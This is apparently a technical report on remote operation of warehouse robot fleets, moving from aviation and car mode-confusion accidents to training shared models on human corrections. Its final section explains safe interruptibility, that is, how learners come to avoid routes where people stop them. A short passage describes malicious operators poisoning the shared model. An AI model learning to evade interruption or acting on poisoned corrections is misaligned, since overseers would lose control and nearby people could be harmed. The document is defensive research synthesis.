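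### China Airlines flight 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilots, possibly to return to the path, but go-around mode was still active.

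According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer followed the captain's instructions and kept pushing the control wheel forward against strong resistance. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to lower the nose. But the autopilot still controlled the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators, and moved it fully nose-up to continue the climb. The stabiliser stayed there when the crew disconnected the autopilots. A stall-protection function then added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over and probably decided to abandon the landing, but the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Aviation Safety Network records that 264 of the 271 people on board died.

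In most other modes, pushing that hard would have disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had developed this feature after an incident in 1985, and the Nagoya aircraft was built with it. A force above 15 kilograms triggered the disconnection, except in go-around mode or during the last 400 feet of an automatic landing. After two more incidents, Airbus issued a bulletin in June 1993 recommending a modification that extended the feature to go-around mode above 400 feet.

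China Airlines planned to install the modification when its flight control computers next needed repair, but it sent none for repair in the ten months before the crash. It judged the work not urgent, partly because the bulletin was "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the stabiliser from reaching its extreme position. Its absence was one of 12 factors in the commission's explanation, which also included poor coordination between the pilots and their limited understanding of the automation. The modification became mandatory later in 1994.

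The commission also found a misleading display. If a pilot selected a new vertical mode during a go-around, the words "GO AROUND" disappeared, but part of the function stayed active until the pilot also changed the lateral mode. This was not in the manual.

The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on. If he did, he may have believed that the crew could keep overriding them, and the commission suggests his experience on the Boeing 747 as one possible reason. Pilots could have made a similar mistake when moving between two A300s. Once some airlines began installing the modification, a hard push in go-around mode disconnected the autopilot on a modified aircraft, but on an unmodified one the autopilot stayed on and counteracted the push.

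### Hands-free cars and a survey ship

In some cars, too, what the driver must do depends on the mode. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and it has hands-required and hands-free modes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people died, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact.

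Both crashes can be explained without mode confusion. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment system and relied too much on the automation. It found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by substance use, was speeding, and had disengaged from driving, probably because of a phone and overreliance on the automation. Both drivers may have known which mode was on, in which case a clearer label would not have helped them.

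Ford's driver-monitoring camera did not prevent this, partly because a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer. A warehouse company would make a similar mistake if it treated any click as proof that an operator was paying attention.

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. That probably made no difference in these two crashes, which the NTSB thinks were beyond what the braking systems could handle. But it means two cars in hands-free mode can respond differently to the same obstacle.

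Investigators can identify mode confusion only if they know what mode the machine was in. One set of data from the San Antonio car shows driving mode changes but ends about five and a half minutes before the crash. No federal rule requires carmakers to record data about partial automation. A robot fleet should record the mode, the version and the operator's screen throughout every intervention.

The loss of the New Zealand navy survey ship *Manawanui* is a clearer recent case of mode confusion. The ship ran onto a reef off Samoa in October 2024 and later sank. An official inquiry found that the bridge crew had not realised the autopilot was on.

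### The version as a hidden mode

The version of the shared model can affect what a command does, just as the mode can, but operators' screens may not show it. Suppose robots 57 and 58 have both stopped in front of hanging film. Robot 58 loaded version 13 at noon, but robot 57 still runs version 12 because an operator was driving it then. Both screens show "autonomous, waiting for help", and the operator presses "continue" on each. Robot 57 creeps through the film, as version 12 always does. Robot 58 turns into the next aisle, where somebody is stacking jars, because version 13 has learned to take a quicker detour.

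The operator gave both robots the same command in the same situation, and nothing on her screen indicated that the results would differ. She also had little reason to suspect a difference, because the versions behave alike most of the time. She might handle dozens of calls after an update before meeting a case in which they differ.

A version is harder to learn than an autopilot mode. Airbus's engineers could write down what a hard push does in go-around mode because they had designed it. Version 13's response to hanging film came from training rather than design, and the robot's engineers may not know that it changed. Showing "version 13" on the screen is useful for records, but the operator cannot tell from it what the robot will do.

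The evidence for this effect in robot fleets is indirect, and the size of the effect is unknown. In Bansal and colleagues' web game, which showed the harm from new kinds of error, people judged advice rather than commanding machines. The Nagoya report describes aircraft that responded differently to the pilot, but it did not test how pilots coped with both kinds.

### Searching for disagreements before release

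Engineers can find some of these faults before anyone operates the robot. They describe the robot as a state machine, which lists its modes and the events that switch it between them. They then write a second, simpler state machine for the operator's mental model, which is what she thinks the robot will do. A program called a model checker runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence in which the robot's behavior differs from what the operator expects.

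Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied the method to the missed altitude. He gave the pilot's mental model two simple beliefs, that one control sets how the aircraft climbs and that another sets whether it stops at the chosen altitude. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, but the program found that it introduced a new surprise. Fixing that exposed a third. After one more change, the program found no disagreements in any of the seven remaining states. Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot, so his study demonstrates the method but can't be used to judge the aircraft.

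The robot with the timeout is simple enough to check by hand. It has three modes, and its pause button also works as a resume button.

| Event | What the robot does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| She presses "take control" | Stops and enters human mode | The same |
| She presses "hand back" | Goes from human to autonomous mode | The same |
| She presses "pause" | Pauses, or returns to autonomous mode if already paused | The same |
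| 60 seconds pass without a command | Returns to autonomous mode | No change of mode |

The search starts with the robot in autonomous mode and the operator aware of it. It applies each event, records the robot's new mode and the mode the operator would expect, then repeats the process from each resulting combination. The actual and expected modes each have three possible values, so there are only nine combinations. The dangerous ones are those in which the robot is autonomous while the operator thinks it is paused or under her control.

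Two events are enough to leave the expert mistaken about which mode the robot is in. If she pauses the robot or takes control of it, and 60 seconds then pass, it drives itself while she thinks it is still paused or under her control. The second case is what happened during the phone call.

An obvious repair is to make the timeout pause the robot instead, but like the repair that Rushby tested, this removes one surprise and creates another. The search now finds a sequence in which she takes control, the timeout pauses the robot, and she presses "pause" because she thinks it is still in human mode. The button now works as "resume", so the robot drives off when she meant to pause it.

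Separate "pause" and "resume" buttons solve that problem. The remaining dangerous sequence is to take control, wait for the timeout and then press "resume", but the operator would have little reason to press it if she thought she was driving.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot who may misremember the mode but checks an indicator light before every action. In his final design, this check removed the surprises that followed the pilot's own actions. He considered it unimportant if the pilot was wrong between actions. That is too lenient for a robot among people, because with the original timeout, robot 57 starts moving while the operator does nothing. If she checks the light only before her next command, she checks it too late. The timeout therefore has to leave the robot stationary, however good the display is.

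Accounting for versions requires a further check, because the screen may look the same for two robots that will respond differently to a command. Even an operator with an accurate mental model then can't predict the result from the screen alone. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann for an example in an autopilot in use at the time. To find such cases, engineers can group all the robot's states by what the screen shows and look for groups in which one command has more than one result. "Autonomous, waiting for help" fails this check if versions 12 and 13 respond differently to "continue".

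Rushby suggests checking a mental model of one aircraft type against another type to find what pilots need to learn when they switch. Engineers could similarly compare what operators believe about version 12 with how version 13 behaves. A learned policy has no list of rules to put into a state machine, so the engineers would have to find its responses by running both versions on recorded situations when deciding whether to release the update.

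The ordinary software around the policy, such as the buttons, timeouts and rules for changing mode, does have such a list. Engineers can check that software while assuming that the policy may request help or propose any movement at any time. Rushby explains that if a loosely described system cannot reach a dangerous state, a more restricted form of it cannot either. If the check finds no way to reach a dangerous state, that result would therefore hold for versions 13, 14 and 15, as long as the surrounding software stays the same. It would show that the robot cannot start driving while the operator thinks it is paused, but not that it drives well.

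The method finds disagreements only with the mental models that engineers think of. Letting a few operators try the system would still be worthwhile, because they may believe things that no engineer would guess. Rushby notes that the method also does not cover problems caused by overloaded attention or difficulty recalling the right model.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
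|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary modes, timeouts and double-purpose buttons | Fewer options; a forgotten robot stays parked | Sarter and Woods recommend fewer modes; the worked example shows how a timeout creates confusion |
| Make an urgent human command work the same way in every mode | Accidental commands take effect too | Investigators thought it would have prevented the extreme stabiliser position at Nagoya |
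| Sound an alert when the mode changes by itself | Nuisance alarms | Investigators thought an alert would have drawn the Nagoya crew's attention |
| Show the mode, the version and what has changed | Screen space, and work after every update | An indicator helped in Rushby's simulated case, if the pilot looked |
| Train operators on modes and updates | Time away from calls, repeated after updates | Some pilots could describe the modes but did not use that knowledge |
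| Ask for confirmation of risky commands | Delay and interruptions | Mostly reasoning; Sarter and Woods warn of interruptions at the wrong time |

Removing modes is the best place to start, because operators cannot confuse modes that do not exist. Sarter and Woods acknowledge that designers often have reasons for adding them, such as the needs of different customers. The warehouse timeout also has a purpose, which is to keep a robot that an operator forgets from blocking an aisle. Pausing the robot and returning it to the queue for help would prevent this without letting it drive off.

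Stop commands should work the same way in every mode and every version. In the modified Airbus, pushing the wheel still did not disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet in go-around mode. An exception like that is dangerous because the command usually works, so people learn to rely on it.

Alerts should be used more sparingly. The A300-600's designers originally included a sound that played whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it entirely while the autopilot was flying. Reducing the noise but keeping the warning would have been better. In the warehouse, if all 100 calls an hour involved a takeover, a sound for each takeover and hand-back would play every 18 seconds on average, and operators would soon ignore it. The company should reserve the sound for changes that the operator did not command.

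Even a good alert cannot help somebody who is already pressing a button, as the captain was when the autopilot changed mode. The robot could hold any command except a stop command that arrives within a second of an automatic mode change, and ask the operator to confirm it. Such coincidences should be rare, so this would add little work. Sarter and Woods note that systems that block mistaken commands usually have to work out what the user intended. This rule avoids that difficulty because it relies only on the command's timing.

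Training is necessary but a weak defence by itself. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that routine training could only partly prepare crews for rare emergencies, and asked for a review of the automation's design. In the warehouse, training would also go out of date every Monday. Twenty minutes of weekly practice for each of the seven operators would take a little over two working hours in total, which is manageable. That time would be best spent on recorded situations in which the new version behaves differently, because operators who only read a list of changes would probably know about them but, like the pilots, not use that knowledge.

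The screen should describe a relevant change when the operator needs to know about it. When she opens a call from robot 58, the screen could show "version 13: may take another aisle at hanging film" and the path the robot plans to take. The path is more reliable than the note because it comes from the running version and doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the change. However, the path takes her a few seconds to check, and the robot may later change its plan if something new appears.

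The company can also make the version matter less by defining the important commands outside the shared model. "Continue" could always mean that the robot follows the path on the operator's screen at no more than 0.3 metres a second until it is past the obstacle, and stops and asks again if the policy proposes a different path. Robot 58 would then have shown its detour before turning into the next aisle. The operator would not have to remember which version she was commanding. The fleet would lose some of the speed it gained from training, but only for a few metres after each call.

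## Turning human corrections into training data for the shared model

When an operator drives robot 57 past the hanging film, the system records what she does. Training the shared model on that recording may keep the other 199 robots from stopping for the same reason, but it may also teach them her mistakes. The company has to decide which of her actions to copy and how much to trust them.

### Why corrections are valuable

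The simplest way to train a policy is to have people demonstrate a task and train the policy to imitate them. But skilled demonstrators seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. When the policy drifts slightly off course, its cameras show scenes unlike those in the training data, so it performs worse and drifts further.

Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong. It would take an average of 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A robot that recovered after each mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps in the 100-step task and 0.2 in the 200-step task.

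A correction teaches the policy how to recover because it begins in a state that the policy reached. A demonstration of driving down a clear aisle doesn't show what to do when film is wrapped round the gripper. Direct control is the best source of recovery examples because a stop command shows that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done, and an answer to a question contains no movements to imitate.

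### DAgger, HG-DAgger and Sirius

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used this idea in a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action she would have taken. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy on all the data, and repeat the process. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people correct robots, describes the benefit of such methods as a change from quadratic to linear growth in errors, as in the example above.

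Labelling is awkward with a physical robot, because the expert has to say how far she would have pushed the joystick without seeing the robot respond. HG-DAgger (2019), a human-gated version of DAgger, lets her watch the robot and take over when she sees fit. Her actions while in control become the new training examples.

Corrections collected in this way can greatly improve policies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that policies trained on demonstrations of five tabletop tasks succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. Further training on corrections from several robots raised the average to 81.0%.

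Sirius (2023) gives human corrections more weight in training and gives the robot's actions just before a takeover less, on the assumption that those actions made the takeover necessary. Suppose a recording contains 900 ordinary robot actions, 60 from just before a takeover and 240 human ones. With equal weights, the human actions account for 20% of the total weight. With weights of 1, 0 and 3, chosen here for illustration, they account for 44%, and the policy no longer learns to imitate the 60 actions from just before the takeover.

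### Learning from a working fleet

*SOP*, the fleet training system described earlier, runs this process continuously, with a central learner retraining the shared model while the robots work. Wang and colleagues built on that system but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the outcomes of its attempts. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it ends in success and 0 otherwise, whether or not a human took over.

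One policy ran on 16 robots across eight tasks. Four robots restocked shelves, coolers and freezers. The other 12 worked in groups of three on brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. These longer jobs usually took three to five minutes. People stepped in when they judged that a robot needed correcting. In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience.

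The learner also had 652.5 hours of older recordings, including demonstrations, runs by earlier policies, and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. About half of each training batch came from these recordings, which should help the policy keep its existing skills, and half came from new experience. If the learner sampled evenly within each set, an hour of new experience counted more than 40 times as much as an old hour after the first hour of the run, when the fleet had collected perhaps 15 robot-hours, and about 11 times as much by the end. A bad correction early in the run could therefore have a large effect.

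| Training | Four restocking tasks | Four long jobs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The same method, after four hours of deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The restocking scores are success rates. For long jobs, evaluators instead gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a minor flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robots completed 91% of the teas and cocktails.

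Better use of corrections explains only part of why Wang and colleagues' method outperformed HG-DAgger. Their method could also learn from failed runs and from the recordings of deliberate failure, which HG-DAgger could not use. It was already ahead on the long jobs before it received any new corrections. Deployment then added 0.12 through the corrections and the robots' own attempts combined, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

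HG-DAgger did almost as well on the restocking tasks, so imitation may be enough for short tasks. On the tea task it scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 of the policy trained only on demonstrations. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human corrections limited it on long tasks.

### When the robot and the human share an episode

With reinforcement learning, the learner has to work out how much each action contributed to a result that may come minutes later. In this system, the policy plans 30 actions at a time, or one second of movement. The learner gives each such sequence a target value,

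y = r + γᴴ × V,

where r is the reward earned during the sequence, V is the estimated value of the state it leads to, and H is 30. The discount γ is 0.9999, so later rewards count for slightly less. Because r is zero until the episode ends, news of success in a four-minute job has to travel back through 240 of these targets.

A longer target speeds this up by adding the rewards over several sequences before using an estimate. Wang and colleagues used ten-second targets for the long jobs while training on old recordings. During deployment they found long targets less effective and used one-second targets instead. They suggest one possible reason is that a long target often spans both the policy's actions and a human's.

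Suppose robot 57 starts to pull film into its wheels, and three seconds later an operator takes over and frees it. A ten-second target would credit the robot's action with the state the operator left it in. A one-second target would use the state before the operator stepped in, when the robot had film in its wheels. The estimated value of that state may still be too high if operators usually rescue robots from it, so the shorter target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

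### Filtering the corrections

Imitation needs more careful filtering, because the policy copies the human's actions without asking how well they worked. In the correction stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the system stores only successful runs and marks every action in them as human or policy. It then uses a sequence of 30 actions as a training target only if the human supplied all of them. With m(t) equal to 1 for a human action and 0 for a policy action, a sequence that starts at step t qualifies if

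m(t) × m(t+1) × … × m(t+H−1) = 1.

A single policy action makes the product zero. The rule is easier to see with a recording of 12 actions and sequences of four:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | P | P | P | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | P | P |

The sequences that start at steps 4 through 7 qualify, but the one that starts at step 8 does not, because it includes the policy's action at step 11. The system also drops the first few starting points after each takeover, since people often hesitate or move abruptly as they take control. If it drops two, the sequences that start at steps 6 and 7 remain, and no target includes the operator's first two actions.

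At 30 actions a second, a forty-second drive past the film produces 1,171 qualifying sequences before the system drops the first few. A correction that lasts less than a second produces none, unless it continues to the end of the run, where shorter sequences count. The rule would discard a quick swerve away from someone's foot, even though that may be the operator's most important action of the day. A company that wants to keep such corrections has to save them separately.

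The last filter removes examples with the highest errors, meaning those where the policy's prediction differs most from the human's action. The researchers had noticed that roughly 5 to 10% of the examples in their batches had unusually high errors. The filter sets its cut-off at a chosen percentile of the batch's errors or at a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. For example, if the percentile is the 90th and the minimum is 0.5, a batch of ten with nine errors below 0.3 and one of 2.0 loses only the example with the 2.0 error. If the largest error were 0.4, the filter would keep all ten.

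The researchers acknowledge that a large error does not by itself show that the human was wrong. The operator's hand may have slipped, or she may have done something right that the policy has not yet learned. If only one operator backs out of the film and everyone else pushes through, the filter may keep dropping her examples because the policy keeps predicting the opposite. Her examples stay in the stored data, so someone could review those that the filter drops most often. It is unclear how much any of these filters helps, because the researchers tested individual design choices at a later stage of training.

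### How often the human is right

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the underlying assumption that a correction improves on what the robot was doing. Eight people who knew how to control robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers also trained a reference model to estimate how soon the robot would finish the task after a given action. By that measure, the share of corrections in which the human's action was better than the robot's ranged from 51.8%, which is close to chance, to 69.9%, depending on the participant.

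Corrections were also worse than demonstrations. After a human's corrective action, finishing the task would take on average 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of the corrections left the robot further from its goal. This may be partly because people mostly took over when progress had stalled, so they often started from an awkward position.

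These figures probably understate how well the participants did. The reference model is a learned estimate and measures only speed, so an operator who slowly detoured round a colleague would score badly. Participants also sometimes used a different method that worked, such as grasping an object from the opposite side. They had two camera views and a simplified controller, which resembles remote work in a warehouse, but their robot was still learning simple tasks, so its mistakes would differ from those of a robot that usually succeeds.

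An operator's skill also depends on the task. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators each attempted every task 20 times by remote control. In phone packaging, which involves putting a phone and its accessories into a box, they each succeeded between 5 and 19 times. The operator who succeeded 5 times arranged flowers successfully in all 20 attempts, while one of the operators who succeeded 19 times did the flower task successfully only 12 times. A company therefore needs to record how well each operator does each task, because it can't choose its experts once and use their corrections for everything.

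Teegavarapu and colleagues propose using corrections as hints. Their method adds a small bonus to the estimated value of human actions, which encourages the policy to try similar ones. The results determine which of these it keeps. A separate estimate that excludes the bonus prevents it from also raising the estimated value of the robot's actions before the takeover. The bonus loses its influence as takeovers become rare.

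On a two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. A similar method without the bonus never succeeded, although humans had controlled the robot for more of its training (25.2% of steps against 18.1%). In a second task, pouring coffee beans, the method with the bonus succeeded seven times and the other three times, but each had only ten attempts. When the researchers simulated corrections from a perfect expert, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive. Imitation is therefore a reasonable choice if a company has checked that its operators are reliable at the task. Otherwise, it is safer to treat their corrections as hints.

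### One operator's habit in every robot

Operators can disagree even when each has a good method. Suppose half of them drive forward through the film and half reverse and take the next aisle. A policy that predicts the average of their movements would hardly move, and the robot was already hardly moving when it called for help. Newer policies, including those in both fleet studies, can generate either movement. They may still start to reverse and then switch to driving forward, so a simple rule for operators in common situations is useful. But the company should ask why operators differ before it imposes one, because those who reverse may have noticed that people often stand behind the film.

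A habit that is right in one place can also spread to places where it is wrong. Suppose the company opens a second warehouse, where film hangs in a doorway to keep out draughts and a barrier keeps people away. Operators there drive robots through the film 90 times a week, while operators in the first warehouse reverse them ten times. If each correction counts equally, nine in ten training examples will show a robot pushing through the film, and Monday's update may teach robots in the first warehouse to do the same.

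Giving both sites equal weight would only reduce the share to half. The policy needs a way to distinguish the sites, such as a site label among its inputs. The company could also prevent robots in the first warehouse from pushing through film unless an operator confirms it, whatever the policy proposes.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on corrections from a single robot made two policies fail in nearly every attempt. After training on demonstrations, one policy assembled a stool in 63.3% of attempts. Training on the single robot's corrections cut this to 1.7%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success at charging a phone fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. With corrections from four robots, the same method reached 80.0% for the stool and 59.2% for the phone.

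The researchers suggest that the policies had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, but human habits were probably not the only problem, because in a later stage without corrections, training on the successful runs of just two robots lowered success at phone charging from 60.0% to 40.0%. A company should therefore check how many operators, robots and places new data came from before using it.

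### Mistaken and malicious corrections

The filters would not catch an operator who is consistently wrong. For example, an operator might always set bins down too hard but still deliver them. Her runs count as successes, and she supplied every action in her sequences. The policy soon learns to predict her movements, so its prediction errors on them are no longer high. If she answers more calls than her colleagues, the last filter might drop their gentler movements as unusual.

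An operator who wanted to cause harm, or an intruder with a stolen password, could exploit the same weakness without supplying many corrections. If the robots rarely meet a red line on the floor, ten recordings of a robot driving over it may be nearly all the examples of that situation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. Neither fleet study tests a deliberate attack, so it is unknown how easily one could succeed.

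The company can reduce the risk by recording the operator and site for every intervention. It can then limit each operator's share of the corrections for each kind of situation, rather than their share of the whole dataset. A second operator should review any correction that would change how robots behave near people before it is used for training. With 100 calls an hour, nobody could review every correction, but these should be a small share.

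If the shared model has learned from a bad correction, the company has to go back to a version from before the correction and retrain without it, because deleting the recording doesn't remove what the model learned. The company can do this only if it has kept the old version and knows which interventions went into each later one.

### Learning without new corrections

A large fleet can also learn from its own successes. After the correction stage, the 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* practised phone packaging without new demonstrations or corrections. This raised their success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, which is the drop in failures mentioned earlier.

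The researchers call this general approach, in which robots pool their experience to improve a shared policy, Collective Experience Learning. Their method, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning, uses failures to choose which parts of successful runs to emphasize in training, and the policy never imitates the failed actions. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It selects the ten best matches, adds a second on either side of each, and trains the policy on those stretches more often.

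The search was essential in a test with 16 robots. With it, success was 86.7%. When the learner instead sampled all successful runs evenly, success was only 64.2%, lower than before this stage began. Fleet size mattered as well:

| Robots used in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at phone packaging | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With eight robots or fewer, the policy ended up below the 79.2% it started from. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had both more data and more variety. The experiment does not show which mattered more.

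Two other methods that kept using human corrections reached 85.0% and 75.0% from the same starting policy. This is weak evidence against corrections, because those methods learned from far less new experience. One used about 40 runs on a single robot and the other used 458, while the 96-robot fleet collected 9,834. By the end, though, the fleet's policy was more reliable than the six human operators, who succeeded in 75.0% of attempts on average. Imitating more of their corrections at that point could have made the policy worse.

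People still did a lot of the work. They supplied the original demonstrations, and then corrections in 978 successful runs of phone packaging, in which they controlled the robot 58.4% of the time. If those runs were of typical length, people spent roughly 18 hours controlling the robot. The method replaced this skilled work with simpler work during the 96-robot run, when people watched for danger, reset the table after each attempt and marked the attempt as a success or a failure. Assuming 30 seconds for each reset and label, 9,834 attempts would take about 82 hours, enough to keep 12 people busy throughout the run.

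It also needs successes to copy. If no robot has ever got past hanging film, the search will find nothing useful, and somebody has to show the fleet how. The warehouse should therefore use corrections for situations its robots cannot yet handle, and rely on the robots' own successes once they can usually handle them.

That makes the definition of success very important. In the study, people judged each attempt against detailed written criteria, and a robot that skipped a step failed even if the box looked right at the end. If a warehouse checked only whether the bin arrived, it would record a success when a robot pushed blindly through the film, and the fleet would learn to repeat that behavior.

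## Keeping interruptions from teaching the wrong lesson

Interventions can change what a fleet learns even when the robots have done nothing that needs correcting. Suppose cleaners work in one aisle for a month, and operators turn robots back there. A learner that receives lower rewards in that aisle may send all 200 robots by a longer route, and they may keep avoiding the aisle after the cleaners have left.

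### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. The outdoor job then averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers set the rewards to favour the outdoor job.

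They solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of a part of its task. An interruption has a rule I for when it starts, a policy for the agent to follow during it (such as standing still), and a probability θ that the agent obeys the signal. In state s, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I(s) and its own policy otherwise.

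An agent is safely interruptible if, under any rule and interruption policy, its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task while θ rises towards 1. It should learn to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. This definition concerns what the agent learns from being overruled, rather than whether it should defer to a human, as in the off-switch game.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

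Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × target.

Here α sets how far the entry moves. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

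Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually took next.

Suppose robot 57 can take a detour worth 8 or a shortcut through the cleaners' aisle. Halfway along the shortcut, driving on brings the total to 10, while turning back leaves 4. The robot would always drive on, but an operator turns it back half the time. With no discount (γ = 1), the two algorithms settle on these values for the shortcut:

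Sarsa: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Q-learning: the higher of 10 and 4, which is 10.

Sarsa therefore learns to take the detour, while Q-learning still prefers the shortcut. If both estimates start at 10 and α is 0.1, a single interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 and leaves Q-learning's at 10. In the long run, Sarsa switches to the detour if operators interrupt more than a third of the robot's trips.

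Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change. The new version, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate using the next action the robot's own policy would have chosen, even if the operator imposed a different one. In the example, that action is driving on, so the estimate returns to 10.

Safe interruptibility lowers the robot's reward while the interruptions last. The Q-learning robot keeps choosing a shortcut that earns it 7 on average when it could earn 8. That loss is worth accepting if the cleaners leave at the end of the month. If something will permanently block the aisle half the time, Sarsa's choice is the right one, and the company should treat the blockage as part of the task.

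The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If an operator always turned the robot back, it could not learn the value of driving on, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent sometimes disregard the signal. One of their schedules sets the probability of obeying to θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, a robot would have a 10% chance of ignoring a stop on its 100th visit and a 1% chance on its 10,000th. No warehouse could accept that near people, but a fleet can usually obey every stop and get the experience from uninterrupted trips or simulation instead.

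### Interruptions that reach other robots

Q-learning protects a robot from the effects of its own interruptions but not from those of its neighbours. Suppose robot 58 follows robot 57 down the shortcut, and an operator stops robot 57. Robot 58 has to wait and gets 4 instead of 10. Because nobody overrode robot 58, it is recorded as having chosen to drive on and done badly. If this happens half the time, Q-learning also arrives at 7.

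*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when the car behind is very close, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for arriving quickly, so the rear car learns to follow too closely, although nobody has ever interrupted it.

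With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the earlier definition no longer works. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires agents to keep trying every action in every state. It also requires that the probability of any particular update, given the estimates, state and action, not depend on how often people interrupt.

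Agents that record everyone's actions can meet these conditions with Q-learning. Robot 58 would keep one value for driving on while robot 57 moves and another for driving on while robot 57 stands still, so the 10 and the 4 never mix. But with only five actions each, 200 robots have 5²⁰⁰ combinations of actions, a number with 140 digits.

Agents that record only their own actions fail the second condition, even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so when the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward 10% of the time. If an operator forces the second agent to play 1 in half of all rounds, that rate falls to 5%, and nothing in the first agent's records shows why.

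El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling every agent whenever someone interrupts any of them, and discarding the interrupted steps before training. Robot 58 then learns only from trips on which robot 57 kept moving, and its estimate returns to 10. They prove that this pruning restores dynamic safe interruptibility.

Taken literally, pruning would discard more than 99% of the company's records if every call counted as an interruption, because at 100 three-minute calls an hour, all seven warehouse operators are free at once only about 0.6% of the time. The company could instead discard only the records of robots in the same aisle. This compromise is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover it, because delays can spread from one aisle to the next.

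Pruning can also hide danger. Suppose nine in ten crossings of a loading bay earn 10, while one in ten ends in a near-collision that the company scores at −50. The average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If operators step in only after a near-collision and the company discards those crossings, the average of the remaining crossings is 10, and the fleet will prefer the loading bay to a safe route worth 8.

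The proof rules this out by assuming that interruptions depend on the state and the agents' actions, not on what happens next. It also assumes that every agent sees the complete state. An operator breaks the second assumption when she stops a robot because she has noticed someone its cameras missed, and stops like hers are the ones the company most needs to keep.

### Which action to record

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend these results to anything that changes an agent's actions, including automatic limits and damaged motors. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without interference,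 this is the policy's own probability of choosing a.

| Learner | How overrides affect what it learns |
|---|---|
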